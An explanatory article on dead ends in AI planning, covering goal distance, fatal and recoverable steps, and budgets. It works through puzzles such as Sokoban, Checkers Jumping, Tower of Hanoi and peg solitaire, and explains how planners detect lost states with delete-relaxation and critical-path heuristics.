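# Dead ends in planning: why one wrong decision can make a goal unreachable, and how agents guard against it

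## What does it mean for a goal to become unreachable?

In artificial intelligence, planning is the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The agent is whoever or whatever chooses the actions, such as a person solving a puzzle, a warehouse robot, or a program that books travel. In many planning problems, a bad choice only delays the agent. In others, one action can put the agent in a situation from which no sequence of actions leads to the goal. Planning researchers call such a situation a dead end. Dead ends occur in puzzles, in robotics, and on real computer systems, where an AI agent may be unable to undo an action.

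### A box in a corner

Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s, is a standard test problem for planning programs. The player walks around a warehouse, a grid of walls and floor squares, moving one square at a time up, down, left or right. The goal is to get every box onto a storage square, and there are as many boxes as storage squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square further, but if a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The player cannot pull a box.

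Suppose the player pushes a box into a corner that is not a storage square, with walls above it and to its left. The push is legal, and the player can still walk about and push other boxes. But to push this box right, the player would have to stand to its left, and to push it down, the player would have to stand above it. Walls fill both of those places, and they also block any push up or to the left. The box will never move again, so the player can no longer solve the level. *PACE* (2026), a paper on how often an agent should stop to decide during a long task, contrasts this with the sliding-tile puzzle, where the player can always slide a tile back.

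A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. For Sokoban, *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a pair (p, B), where p is the player's square and B is the set of squares holding boxes. The state can leave out the walls because they never change. An *action* turns one state into another, and a *goal state* is any state that meets the goal, which in Sokoban means that B is exactly the set of storage squares. The *state graph* has a point for every state and an arrow from one state to another wherever an action leads there. A *path* is a chain of arrows, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions whose path runs from the starting state to a goal state.

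*Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2005), a study of 30 standard planning problems, defines the *goal distance* gd(s) of a state s as the length of a shortest path from s to a goal state. If no such path exists, gd(s) = ∞ and s is a *dead end*. A state with a finite goal distance is a *live state*. A *fatal step* is an action that takes the agent from a live state into a dead end.

In a three-by-three room with one box and a storage square in the middle of the right-hand wall, the box has nine possible squares and the player has the remaining eight, which gives 72 states. When the box is in the middle, the player can walk round to its left side and push once, so gd(s) is between 1 and 5, depending on where the player stands. When the box is on the storage square, gd(s) = 0. These two box positions account for 16 live states. The other 56 states are dead ends, because a box against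 the top, bottom or left wall can only slide along that wall into a corner, where it sticks. Three of the four possible pushes from the middle therefore lead to dead ends.

In 24 of those 56 dead ends the box is not yet in a corner and can still move, and in all 56 the player can keep walking forever, so an agent in a dead end may still have actions available. Some authors also use "dead end" for a blind alley in a maze. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026), for instance, uses "dead ends" for maze corridors that only make the plan longer, and "trap states" for Sokoban positions from which the goal is unreachable. An agent in a blind alley can walk back out, so in the planning sense it is in a live state, not a dead end.

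Real levels are too large for this kind of counting. *Sokoban* (1999), a slide from a conference talk on search, puts the game's search space at about 10⁹⁸ states, against 10¹³ for the 15-puzzle, the familiar frame of sliding tiles. The definitions still apply, and they contain an asymmetry that Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019), in *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, point out. For any state s that is not itself a goal,

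gd(s) = 1 + the smallest gd(s′) among the states s′ that one action can reach.

Therefore, s is a dead end only if every successor is one. A program can show that s is live by finding a single path to the goal, but to show that s is a dead end, it has to rule out every path.

### Losing the way back, losing time, losing the goal

An *irreversible action* is one after which the agent cannot return to the state it left. Such an action does not necessarily make the goal unreachable. Someone who drops a letter into a postbox cannot get it out again, but this does no harm if the goal was to post the letter. In the small Sokoban room, once the box stands on the storage square against the right-hand wall, the player can never bring it back to the middle, but the level is solved. Hoffmann's classification includes a class of problems that have irreversible actions but no dead ends.

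A *recoverable error* is a wrong step that wastes time or resources but leaves the goal reachable, such as a wrong turn that makes a driver ten minutes late. A recoverable error can still be irreversible. A cook cannot put spilled milk back in the carton, but if there is a second carton in the fridge, the spill only delays dinner.

If a tailor has only one length of cloth and cuts it too short for the coat a customer ordered, the tailor cannot undo the cut, and no later work will produce the coat. The cut is therefore fatal, but it might have been fine if the customer had ordered a waistcoat. Whether an action is reversible depends only on the arrows in the state graph, but whether it is fatal also depends on the goal.

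Goal distance distinguishes these cases. An action that leads from a live state s to a state s′ can reduce the goal distance by at most one. If gd(s′) = gd(s) − 1, the action lies on a shortest path. If gd(s′) is larger than that but finite, the action is a recoverable error that adds 1 + gd(s′) − gd(s) actions to the route. For example, a player in the small room might stand to the left of the box, one push from the solution, and walk up instead. The goal distance rises from 1 to 2, and the error adds two actions, one up and one back down. If gd(s′) = ∞, the action is fatal.

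Every fatal step is irreversible. If the agent could get from the dead end s′ back to the live state s, it could go on from s to the goal, so s′ would not be a dead end. But some irreversible steps, such as posting the letter, are not fatal. An agent that refused every irreversible action would avoid all fatal steps, but it would also refuse actions that leave the goal reachable.

A limit on time or moves can turn a detour into a fatal error, depending partly on whether the state description includes that limit. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested AI models on Sokoban levels with a move limit of three times the length of a reference solution. They replayed each plan and counted a failure as "deadlock" if a solver proved after some push that the level was unsolvable, and as "unfinished" if the moves ran out first. In an unfinished game, the level may have been solvable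 throughout. But if the state includes the number of moves left, a player who has five moves and needs six is in a dead end, and an otherwise harmless detour may have caused it.

### Searching in a model and acting in the world

A planner usually finds its plan by searching a *model*, a description of which actions each state allows and what each action does, rather than by trying actions in the world. The textbook chapter *Problem Solving as Search* describes this kind of search as computation entirely inside the agent, and distinguishes it from the search of a robot that lifts cushions to look for keys. A dead end inside the model does little harm, because the program can go back to an earlier state it has stored and try another action.

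Search programs often run into dead ends. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, 2024) reports dead-end rates between 8.9 and 22 per cent for six search methods solving Sokoban levels. These dead ends occurred in simulated moves, so each visit used up part of the number of states the program was allowed to examine but did not move a real box.

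Acting is different because the agent has only one current state and can leave it only along an arrow. The study notes *Solving Problems by Searching* describe an ideal planning agent that simulates action sequences in its model until one reaches the goal, and only then starts to act. Every state on that path is live because the goal can be reached from it. If the model is right and each action has one certain outcome, the agent will never take a fatal step. It can take one when the model is wrong, when an action has more than one possible outcome, or when it has to act before the search is complete.

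Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018), in *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, studied agents that may have to act before they know a complete path to the goal. A moving robot, for example, must have its next action ready when the current one ends. One of their simulations is a racetrack on which a vehicle can change its speed by at most one square per step in each direction. A vehicle at speed five, heading for a wall too wide to steer around, needs ten squares to stop, because under full braking it covers four, three, two and then one more. If only eight squares lie between it and the wall, it will crash by the third step whatever it does. One step earlier, at speed four with thirteen squares ahead, it could have stopped within six, so the decision to speed up made the crash unavoidable. In the experiments, a standard real-time search method, which looks a limited number of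 states ahead and then commits to an action, kept hitting obstacles on the racetrack and in a simulated traffic crossing. More planning time reduced the collisions but did not prevent them, even when the method could examine 1,000 states per action.

Many computer versions of Sokoban have an undo key, which lets the player recover from pushing a box into a corner. Hoffmann points out in a footnote that one can always add an action that retracts the last step, but some problems will then need that action and others will not. An agent can also use an undo action only if one exists in the world where it acts. For example, it can reverse edits to files by restoring a saved copy of their folder, but it can't take back a letter it has posted.

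Fatal steps are hard to notice partly because they often look like progress. Computing gd(s) is seldom practical, so a program relies on a *heuristic*, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, and this estimate can improve at the step that closes the last route. On the racetrack, the heuristic is the remaining distance divided by the highest speed the vehicle could reach. Cserna and colleagues call it "inherently dangerous", since the states that score best are close to the goal and therefore likely to be fast. In a related flight simulation, an agent at a higher altitude covers more distance per step and is therefore more likely to hit an obstacle. The 2019 paper reports that 95 per cent of the states at altitude 3 were safe, compared with 6 per cent of those at altitude 19. In Sokoban, the problem can be harder to see. The help page of JSoko, a Sokoban program, shows a push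 after which every box can still reach some storage square, but the boxes cannot all do so at once, as happens when two boxes can each reach only the same square. A player who checks the boxes one by one will find nothing wrong, and may store all the others before discovering that the last has nowhere to go. Programs can also learn their estimates from examples, but according to Zawalski and colleagues, these are usually successful solutions, which contain no dead ends, so the training never directly teaches the program to give dead ends a bad score.

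### Policies and chance

Unlike a plan, which covers the states along one path, a *policy* assigns an action to each state, including states the agent reaches by accident. In the small Sokoban room, "walk round to the left of the box, then push right" is a policy that works from every live state.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) is a state graph in which each action leads to its possible next states with known probabilities. For example, a robot's wheels might slip on one move in twenty. The same action in the same live state can therefore bring the agent closer to the goal on one attempt and put it in a dead end on the next.

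## What in a state graph makes one wrong step fatal?

A step is fatal when it leads from a live state, where the goal is still reachable, to a state with no route to the goal. Having few routes to the goal is only part of what makes errors dangerous, as two small puzzles show. Both have a short solution that leaves the player almost no choice of route, but wrong moves are always fatal in the first puzzle and never in the second.

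### Checkers Jumping and the Tower of Hanoi

In Checkers Jumping, red pieces fill the left end of a row of squares and blue pieces fill the right end, with one empty square between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. Red pieces move only right and blue pieces only left. A piece can slide into the empty square if it is next to it, or jump over one piece of the other colour to reach it. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) uses the puzzle to test language models and gives the solution length as (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n pieces a side, or 8 moves when n is 2.

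Writing R for red, B for blue and an underscore for the empty square, the two-a-side game starts at `RR_BB` and ends at `BB_RR`. The player can reach 23 positions:

| Moves made | Live states | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `RR_BB` | none |
| 1 | `R_RBB`, `RRB_B` | none |
| 2 | `RBR_B`, `R_BRB` | `_RRBB`, `RRBB_` |
| 3 | `RBRB_`, `_RBRB` | `RB_RB` |
| 4 | `RB_BR`, `BR_RB` | `RBBR_`, `_BRRB` |
| 5 | `_BRBR`, `BRBR_` | `RBB_R`, `B_RRB` |
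| 6 | `B_RBR`, `BRB_R` | none |
| 7 | `BBR_R`, `B_BRR` | none |
| 8 | `BB_RR` | none |
| Total | 16 | 7 |

The two solutions are mirror images. One opens with a red piece and runs through the live states listed first in each row, and the other opens with a blue piece and runs through those listed second. Either opening works but commits the player to that solution. The player then has a choice only after the first, second and fourth moves, and each time one of the two available moves is fatal. At `R_RBB`, for example, the player should jump a blue piece over a red one. Sliding the other red piece instead gives `_RRBB`, where nothing can move. A player who picks moves at random therefore solves the puzzle with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

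The dead ends are also easier to get into than the live states. Each live state between the start and the goal has a single predecessor, so only one sequence of moves leads to it. But `RB_RB` has two predecessors, because each solution passes through a state one move away from it. `RBB_R` and `B_RRB` also have two predecessors each, and three different sequences of moves lead to each of them. There are ten possible games if play continues until no piece can move, and two of them end at the goal.

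The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack from the first peg to the third, taking one disk at a time from the top of a peg and never placing it on a smaller disk. *Solving the Tower of Hanoi with Random Moves* (Alekseyev and Berger, 2013) explains that n disks have 3ⁿ valid positions, because each disk can be on any peg and the sizes fix the order on each peg. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. With three disks, there are 27 valid positions and only one shortest solution, which takes seven moves.

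By one measure this puzzle is less forgiving than Checkers Jumping. The player has two possible moves at the start and three at each later position on the shortest route, so random play follows that route with probability ½ × (⅓)⁶, or 1 in 1,458. However, the player can always put the last disk back where it came from. All 27 positions are live, and a random player will reach the goal eventually. Alekseyev and Berger prove that the average number of random moves is

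(3ⁿ − 1)(5ⁿ − 3ⁿ) / (2 · 3ⁿ⁻¹),

which for three disks is 1274/9, or about 142.

| | Checkers Jumping, two pieces a side | Tower of Hanoi, three disks |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable states | 23 | 27 |
| Dead ends | 7 | 0 |
| Shortest solution | 8 moves | 7 moves |
| Number of shortest solutions | 2 | 1 |
| Moves the player can take back | none | all |
| Random play | solves 1 game in 8 | always succeeds, after 142 moves on average |

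The two puzzles differ in more than their return routes, but changing one rule of Checkers Jumping isolates the effect of those routes. Suppose pieces could also slide and jump backward. Every solution would still need at least four jumps and four slides, because each red piece has to pass each blue piece and any backward move has to be made up for later. The same two eight-move solutions would therefore still be the only shortest ones. But there would be no dead ends, because a player could retrace any sequence of moves to the start and try again.

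### Bottlenecks and return routes

A *bottleneck* is a state that every route to the goal has to pass through. A graph can consist entirely of bottlenecks and still have no dead ends. In one variant of the Tower of Hanoi, disks can move only between neighbouring pegs, so never directly between the first and the third. The 27 positions of the three-disk puzzle then form a single line, with the full stack on the first peg at one end and on the third peg at the other. The only route between the ends takes 26 moves, and every position is a bottleneck. The only possible mistake is to step back along the line, which adds two moves. A player who moves at random reaches the goal in 26² = 676 moves on average.

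In Checkers Jumping, the states on a solution are also bottlenecks once the player has made the first move. After `R_RBB`, every route to the goal passes through `RBR_B`. A player who slides a red piece instead of jumping misses that state and can't go back to it. A bottleneck therefore makes an error fatal only if the agent can miss it and then can't go back.

Undoing a move can take several moves. In another variant of the Tower of Hanoi, disks can move only clockwise, from the first peg to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third to the first. No single move reverses another, but the player can still get from any position to any other, so no move is irreversible in the sense that matters here. For example, if the player moves the smallest disk by mistake, two more clockwise moves return it to its original peg.

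One-way moves can also be harmless because the agent has no reason to return. In one of Hoffmann's examples, a vehicle and two parcels start at the same place. One-way roads lead from there to the two destinations, and a two-way road joins the destinations. A driver who has loaded both parcels can take either road, deliver the first parcel, and drive on to deliver the second, but taking either road with a parcel left behind is fatal because the driver can't go back for it. Whether the one-way move is fatal here depends on whether the agent still needs something on the side it is leaving.

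Return routes can also make planning easier, because an agent that has rearranged things to achieve one part of a goal can put them back before starting on the next. *The Role of Macros in Tractable Planning* (Jonsson, 2014) describes an algorithm that solves each subproblem once and stores the solution as a "macro", a sequence of actions that later plans can use like a single action. In the Tower of Hanoi, the macros for n − 1 disks can be reused to solve the puzzle with n disks. Jonsson adapts the algorithm to problems in which the parts of the state are reversible and have no circular dependencies, and shows that it solves them in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially.

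### Many solutions, and still easy to lose

In a graph without loops, one can count the routes from each state. Let N(s) be the number of routes from state s to the goal, with N = 1 at the goal itself. For any other state,

N(s) = the sum of N(s′) over the states s′ that one action can reach.

A step is fatal if it leads from a state with at least one route to the goal, N(s) > 0, to a state with none, N(s′) = 0. A step that closes all but one of a million routes is not fatal, because the goal can still be reached. An agent therefore cannot tell how close it is to a dead end from the number of routes it had at the start.

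Peg solitaire is an extreme case. The standard board is a cross of 33 holes, with a peg in every hole except the centre. The player jumps a peg along a row or column, over a neighbouring peg and into an empty hole, then removes the peg that was jumped over. The goal is to leave one peg in the centre. Every jump removes a peg, so every solution takes 31 jumps and no position can recur. Bell (2009), in *Notes on solving and playing peg solitaire on a computer*, counted about 4 × 10¹⁶ solutions. Even so, four jumps can make the goal unreachable. With some other starting holes, three jumps can rule out finishing in the hole that began empty.

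Bell finds the live states by making two lists for each number of pegs. One contains all positions the player can reach from the start, and the other contains all positions from which the player can reach the goal. The live states that can occur in a game are the positions on both lists. A companion web page, *English 33-hole Board Example*, gives the result for every stage of the game, counting rotated and reflected positions as one. Of 23,475,688 reachable positions, 1,679,072 are live, or 7.2 per cent. All positions are live after three jumps, 51 per cent after nine, 8.9 per cent after fifteen, and fewer than 2 per cent after 26.

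A random player does much worse than these percentages suggest, because some positions come up far more often than others. After fifteen random jumps, the chance that the position is still live is below 1 per cent, although 8.9 per cent of the positions at that stage are live. The chance of finishing in the centre is 1 in 74 million. A constant 56 per cent chance of surviving each of the 31 jumps would give the same odds.

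Whether an agent avoids a dead end at each step depends on the share of available actions that lead to live states, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose them. The number of available actions is a poor guide to this share. The web page shows a position with 17 pegs and 17 possible jumps, only one of which still allows a finish in the centre, so a random choice is fatal 16 times out of 17. In the late stages of Checkers Jumping, by contrast, the player has only one move and can't go wrong.

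The number of live states also depends on how strictly the goal is defined. If a game of peg solitaire starts with the hole in the middle of the top edge empty, three jumps can make it impossible to finish with a single peg in that hole. The player can still meet the looser goal of finishing with a single peg anywhere, for example in the centre. Some finishes are impossible from the start, so no wrong step causes the failure. Bell explains that, by a parity rule, a game that starts with the centre empty can end with a single peg only in the centre or in the middle hole of one of the four outer edges.

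Whether a state is a dead end does not depend on how the agent reached it, so a program needs to settle this only once for each state. Bell points out that a search which stores sequences of jumps repeats much of its work on the 33-hole board, because so many sequences lead to the same position. *GATS* (2026), a planner that uses a language model to predict the effects of some actions, avoids this repetition by merging all paths that arrive at the same state. It marks a state as a dead end if no path from there reaches a goal in the part of the graph discovered so far. This mark is provisional because an action the planner has not yet examined might open a path to a goal.

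### From single errors to whole tasks

A simple formula connects the structure of the graph with the chance of completing a long task. Suppose that a task needs T steps. At each step, the agent chooses a wrong action with probability e, and a share f_t of the wrong actions at step t are fatal. The agent avoids a fatal error at that step with probability 1 − e·f_t, so

P(success) = (1 − e·f₁) × (1 − e·f₂) × … × (1 − e·f_T).

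An agent's chance of success depends on both how often it errs and what share of those errors the state graph makes fatal. If an agent errs at 2 per cent of the steps in a 100-step task and every error is fatal, its chance of success is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. If the same agent works in a graph where one error in ten is fatal, its chance is 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. If no error is fatal, its chance is 100 per cent.

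For small e, the product is close to exp(−N), where N = e × the sum of the f_t is the expected number of fatal errors. Halving the error rate therefore helps about as much as halving the share of errors that are fatal. For a given sum, it makes little difference whether the danger is spread over many steps or concentrated in a few. If ten of the 100 steps have f_t = 1 and the rest have f_t = 0, the chance of success is 0.98¹⁰, which is again about 82 per cent.

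In Checkers Jumping, f_t is 1 at the three steps where the player has a choice and can be set to 0 at the other five, where no wrong move exists. The formula gives (1 − e)³, which is 12.5 per cent for a player who chooses at random (e = ½) and 94 per cent for one who errs at 2 per cent of the choices. In the Tower of Hanoi, f_t is 0 at every step.

The formula treats errors as independent and equally likely at every step. When these assumptions are wrong, the true chance of success can be lower or higher than the formula gives. Pushkin and Abbé found that language models playing Checkers Jumping made almost no errors at most steps but failed more than half the time at a few "hard steps". Suppose that four of the 100 steps have an error rate of 50 per cent and the others have none. The average is still 2 per cent, but if every error is fatal, the chance of success falls from 13 to 6 per cent.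 Variation between attempts raises the chance of success. If the agent makes no errors in half of its attempts and errs at 4 per cent of steps in the other half, it succeeds about 51 per cent of the time.

Another assumption is that the agent is equally likely to choose any of the wrong actions, so that the share of fatal actions in the graph equals the share of fatal errors in practice. But fatal steps often look like progress, as on the racetrack, where a vehicle gets a better score by speeding up. If one wrong action in ten is fatal but the agent picks it in half of its errors, f_t is effectively 0.5, and the chance of success over 100 steps is 37 per cent instead of 82.

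The formula also ignores the extra steps after a recoverable error, each of which is another opportunity for a fatal one. Suppose that every recoverable error takes the agent one step further from the goal, and let p be the probability that an agent ever gets one step closer than it is now. Either it chooses correctly at once, or it makes a recoverable error and then has to gain two steps, so

p = (1 − e) + e(1 − f)p².

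With e = 0.02 and f = 0.1, the chance of finishing a 100-step task is p¹⁰⁰, or about 81 per cent, which is less than one percentage point lower than if detours are ignored. For an agent that errs 40 per cent of the time, the simple formula gives a 1.7 per cent chance, while the corrected one gives about two in a million.

Finally, the formula assumes that the agent has unlimited time. A result of 100 per cent means that the agent will eventually reach the goal, but it may take a very long time. Alekseyev and Berger's formula gives an average of about 14.6 million random moves to solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, which can be solved in 1,023.

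### When fuel, time or moves run out

Few agents can make 14.6 million moves, and the Tower of Hanoi has dead ends too once the state includes a limited number of remaining moves. If the player has b moves left and the disks are in position s, the full state is (s, b). An action leads from (s, b) to (s′, b − 1). The player can return to s but not to (s, b), because no move increases b. Every action is then irreversible, even though every position of the disks is still reachable from every other.

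The pair (s, b) is a dead end exactly when the goal distance gd(s) is greater than b. The difference b − gd(s) is the *slack*. A move along a shortest route leaves the slack unchanged, since both numbers fall by one. A wrong move reduces the slack by the number of actions it adds to the route, and is fatal when that number exceeds the slack before the move.

The three-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least seven moves to solve, so with a budget of seven, any wrong move is fatal. There are 216 combinations of a position and a number of moves left, from zero to seven, and a winning player passes through only the eight on the shortest route. A player moving at random would eventually succeed without a move limit, but with seven moves the chance is 1 in 1,458, compared with 1 in 8 for Checkers Jumping. With nine moves, the player could recover from any one mistake, because a wrong move in this puzzle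 adds at most two moves to the solution.

A few spare moves help a careful agent much more than a careless one. Suppose again that a task takes 100 steps and an agent errs 2 per cent of the time, and that every error takes it one step further from the goal but it can always come back. Each error then adds two moves. On the same graph of positions, the agent's chance of success depends on how many moves it has. With exactly 100 moves, the chance is 13 per cent, the same as if every error were fatal. With 104, the agent can make two errors and still succeed, and the chance rises to 65 per cent. With 110, it is 98 per cent.

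Fuel works in the same way, except that the amount left may depend on where the agent has been. Three planning problems that Hoffmann studied handle fuel differently. In Mystery, trucks carry goods along a road map, and each drive uses a unit of fuel stored at the place the truck leaves, which is never replaced. In Mprime, the planner can move fuel to where it is needed but cannot add to the total. In Zenotravel, aeroplanes can refuel, so an extra action can replace the fuel used on a wasted flight.

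Suppose that in Mystery a truck and a parcel are in town A, the parcel has to go to town B, and each town has one unit of fuel. If the truck drives to B without the parcel, it uses up A's fuel. It can drive back and load the parcel, but it can't leave again. The road is two-way, so the empty trip would be a harmless detour if fuel were unlimited, but here it makes the delivery impossible. The truck can still make one more drive after the mistake, so the player may not notice it until the truck is back in A with the parcel on board.

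For the same reason, a program that merges equivalent states has to include the remaining budget in each state. If it records only the positions of the truck and the parcel, it will treat the truck in A with fuel and the truck in A without fuel as the same state. Once it has found a route from A to B, it will count that state as live even when the truck has no fuel.

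## Can a planner tell that a state is already lost?

In the Mystery example, the truck could still drive and load the parcel after the delivery had become impossible. A planner could detect this by following every path from the current state, but most planning problems have far too many states for that. Planners therefore rely on quick tests that examine only the state's description, which catch many dead ends but not all.

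### Why no quick test catches every dead end

Planning programs usually describe problems in a format called STRIPS. A state is a set of *facts* that are true, such as "truck at A". Each action has *preconditions*, the facts that must be true before the agent can take it, an *add list* of facts that it makes true, and a *delete list* of facts that it makes false. The goal is also a set of facts. A problem with n facts can have up to 2ⁿ states, so 300 facts allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

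Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. Planning belongs to this class because a program can search by halving. To check whether a path of at most 2ᵏ steps leads from one state to another, it tries every state as a possible midpoint and checks the two halves, each of at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps. It stores only a few states for each level of halving, which takes roughly n² bits of memory for a problem with n true-or-false facts, but it may need an enormous number of checks.

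"Complete" means that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. A program can quickly translate any other PSPACE problem into a planning problem, so a fast method for planning would solve them all quickly. Nobody knows of one, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete too, so planning stays just as hard when it involves only boxes and walls.

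Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2016) point out in *Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search* that a perfect test for dead ends would have to solve the planning problem itself. This applies to the worst case, and many dead ends, such as a box in a corner, are easy to spot. But a test that is always fast will be wrong or undecided on some problems.

Planners accept that some states will stay undecided. Steinmetz and Hoffmann define a dead-end detector as a function that returns either ∞ for "dead end" or 0 for "don't know". It must return ∞ only for real dead ends, because the search discards those states and a mistake could remove the only route to the goal. If the detector misses a dead end, the search only takes longer.

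### What the delete relaxation misses

Many planners can test for dead ends without extra computation, using the heuristic that already guides their search. The best-known family of heuristics uses the *delete relaxation*, a simplified problem in which the delete lists are empty. Facts then only accumulate, so a truck that drives from A to B is afterwards in both places. The heuristic h⁺(s) is the length of the shortest plan from s in this simplified problem, or ∞ if there is none. Any plan for the original problem also works in the simplified one, so if h⁺(s) = ∞, then s is a dead end. Hoffmann calls a dead end *recognised* if its h⁺ is infinite and *unrecognised* if it is finite.

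Computing h⁺ exactly is NP-hard and, in practice, too slow for large problems. But a program can quickly test whether h⁺ is finite by adding facts until no action adds a new one, then checking whether they include the goal. Hoffmann's planner FF uses an approximation of h⁺ that provably recognises the same dead ends as h⁺ itself.

Suppose that a truck in town A has one unit of fuel and has to reach town C. The only route runs through town B, and each of the two roads uses one unit. The goal is out of reach from the start, but not in the delete relaxation:

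| | Facts in the real problem | Facts in the delete relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | at A, fuel | at A, fuel |
| After driving from A to B | at B | at A, at B, fuel |
| After driving from B to C | impossible | at A, at B, at C, fuel |

In the relaxation the fuel never runs out, so h⁺ = 2. If the truck drives to B, the heuristic becomes ∞, because the next drive needs fuel and no action can supply it. The delete relaxation thus accounts for what the agent has already used, but not for what it still has to use. With ten units of fuel and eleven roads in a row, the estimate would fall by one with each of the first nine drives, which looks like progress, and jump to ∞ only when the tank was empty.

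Hoffmann sorted 30 standard sets of planning problems, known as domains, into four classes:

| Class | State graph | Number of domains | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected | Every arrow has an arrow back | 10 | Tower of Hanoi, parcel delivery without fuel limits |
| Harmless | Some arrows are one-way, but there are no dead ends | 10 | Changing tyres, aeroplanes that can refuel |
| Recognised | There are dead ends, and h⁺ is ∞ at all of them | 4 | Planetary rovers, scheduling machines |
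| Unrecognised | At least one dead end has a finite h⁺ | 6 | Mystery, Mprime, Freecell, Airport, Assembly, Miconic-ADL |

In 24 of the 30 domains, the delete relaxation never misses a dead end, though 20 of those domains have no dead ends. In the rovers domain, for example, a rover makes a fatal error if it picks up a soil sample that is available only once and then has no way to reach a lander and send the results. No action can put the sample back, so the goal is unreachable in the relaxation too.

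The six domains in the last class involve losses that lie ahead. Mystery and Mprime have limited fuel. Freecell is a card game with a few spare cells for cards, and in the relaxation a cell stays free after the player puts a card in it. In Airport, two planes can block each other on a taxiway, but in the relaxation they can move through each other. Miconic-ADL models a lift with rules on who may travel where, and in Assembly the planner builds an object from parts. In all six, Hoffmann could construct arbitrarily long paths of unrecognised dead ends.

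Any search that follows its heuristic downhill gets stuck once it enters such a region. Among the states the agent can reach from an unrecognised dead end, at least one has the lowest h⁺. Its value is above zero because none of these states meets the goal. No state reachable from it has a lower value, so a search that keeps looking for an improvement there will never find one.

The figure of 24 out of 30 comes from a collection of test problems, mostly from planning competitions between 1998 and 2004, that does not include Sokoban. It is weak evidence of how often dead ends go unrecognised in real applications. Hoffmann also considered only solvable problems and classified each domain by its worst problem. In practice, FF often ran into unrecognised dead ends in the larger Freecell problems, but it did well on the competition's Airport problems, which rarely involved the worst cases.

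### Tracking facts together

A planner can detect the truck's problem at the start if it tracks pairs of facts. To drive from B to C, the truck must be at B and have fuel at the same time. Only driving puts the truck at B, and every drive uses up the fuel, so no action can produce the pair "at B and fuel". The truck cannot reach C without that pair, so the heuristic is ∞.

*Critical-path heuristics* make this reasoning general. Let C be a collection of sets of facts that the planner treats as units, and let G be a set of facts it wants to make true. The estimated distance h(s, G) from state s follows three rules:

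- If every fact in G is already true in s, then h(s, G) = 0.
- If G is one of the units in C, then h(s, G) = 1 + the smallest h(s, G′) over all actions that could complete G, where G′ is what must be true before the action. An action can complete G if it adds at least one fact in G and deletes none.
- Otherwise, h(s, G) is the largest h(s, G′) among the units G′ that G contains.

If no action can complete a unit, its distance is ∞. When C contains only single facts, the heuristic is called h¹ and recognises the same dead ends as the delete relaxation. When C also contains all pairs, the heuristic is called h² and recognises the truck's dead end too. With large enough units, the heuristic recognises every dead end, but the number of units soon becomes unmanageable. A task with 300 facts has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. According to Steinmetz and Hoffmann, the heuristic is reasonably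 fast to compute for single facts, takes substantial time for pairs, and is mostly infeasible for triples.

Their solution is to start with single facts and add larger units only when a search has failed for lack of them. In their example, three towns lie in a row, with A in the middle between B and C. A truck in A has two units of fuel. One parcel has to go from B to C and another from C to B, which would take five drives. The program learns that the problem has no solution as follows:

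1. It drives to B, which leaves one unit of fuel, and loads the first parcel. If the truck then drives back to A, its tank is empty, and the heuristic recognises a dead end.
2. The program has now explored everything it can do from B. It cannot label the states there one at a time, because loading and unloading the parcel lead back and forth between two of them, and each would have to wait for the other. Instead, it collects all the states it can reach from there, finds that none is left to explore, and concludes that all of them are dead ends.
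3. The heuristic had given these states a finite value, so the program works backwards from the goal to find what it missed. To deliver the first parcel, the truck has to get to C, and for that it must be in A with fuel left. The truck can be in A, and it has one unit of fuel now, but it cannot have both together, because it would have had to leave B with two units. The program adds "truck in A and one unit left" to C.
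4. It then tests the remaining option, which is to drive to C first. The second parcel requires the same trip in the other direction, so the truck would again have to be in A with one unit left. The heuristic is now ∞, and the program discards this option without exploring it.

Recomputing the heuristic at every state takes time, so the program also extracts a simpler rule from each dead end. It starts by listing every fact that is false in that state. At least one of these facts must be true in any live state. It then removes facts one by one, as long as the heuristic confirms that the shorter list is still valid. In the example, the resulting rule is that a live state must have the truck in A or C, two units of fuel, or the first parcel in C. The program can check such a rule almost instantly, but the rule is weaker than the heuristic and would not have ruled out driving to C first.

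Steinmetz and Hoffmann tested the method on problems with a limited budget, such as fuel or money. The budget ranged from half of what a solution needs, which makes the problem unsolvable, to 1.4 times that amount. Each program had 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory to find a plan or prove that none exists. The table shows how many problems each program settled:

| Program | Deliveries with limited fuel (300 problems) | Rovers with limited energy (300) | Purchases with limited money (50) | Total (650) |
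|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search without learning | 52 | 12 | 17 | 81 |
| The same search with learning | 184 | 208 | 25 | 417 |
| Standard planner | 129 | 13 | 20 | 162 |
| Standard planner with a precomputed test | 251 | 147 | 16 | 414 |

The first two programs differ only in whether they learn, so the improvement must come from units that the program learned at one dead end and then used to detect others. Learning reduced the number of states searched by an average factor of 412 on the delivery problems that both versions solved, and by a factor of 681 on the rover problems.

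The precomputed test in the last row uses merge-and-shrink, a technique that builds a condensed version of the state graph before the search starts. The version in the table recognises every dead end. This is consistent with the complexity result because the program may run out of time or memory before it finishes building the condensed graph.

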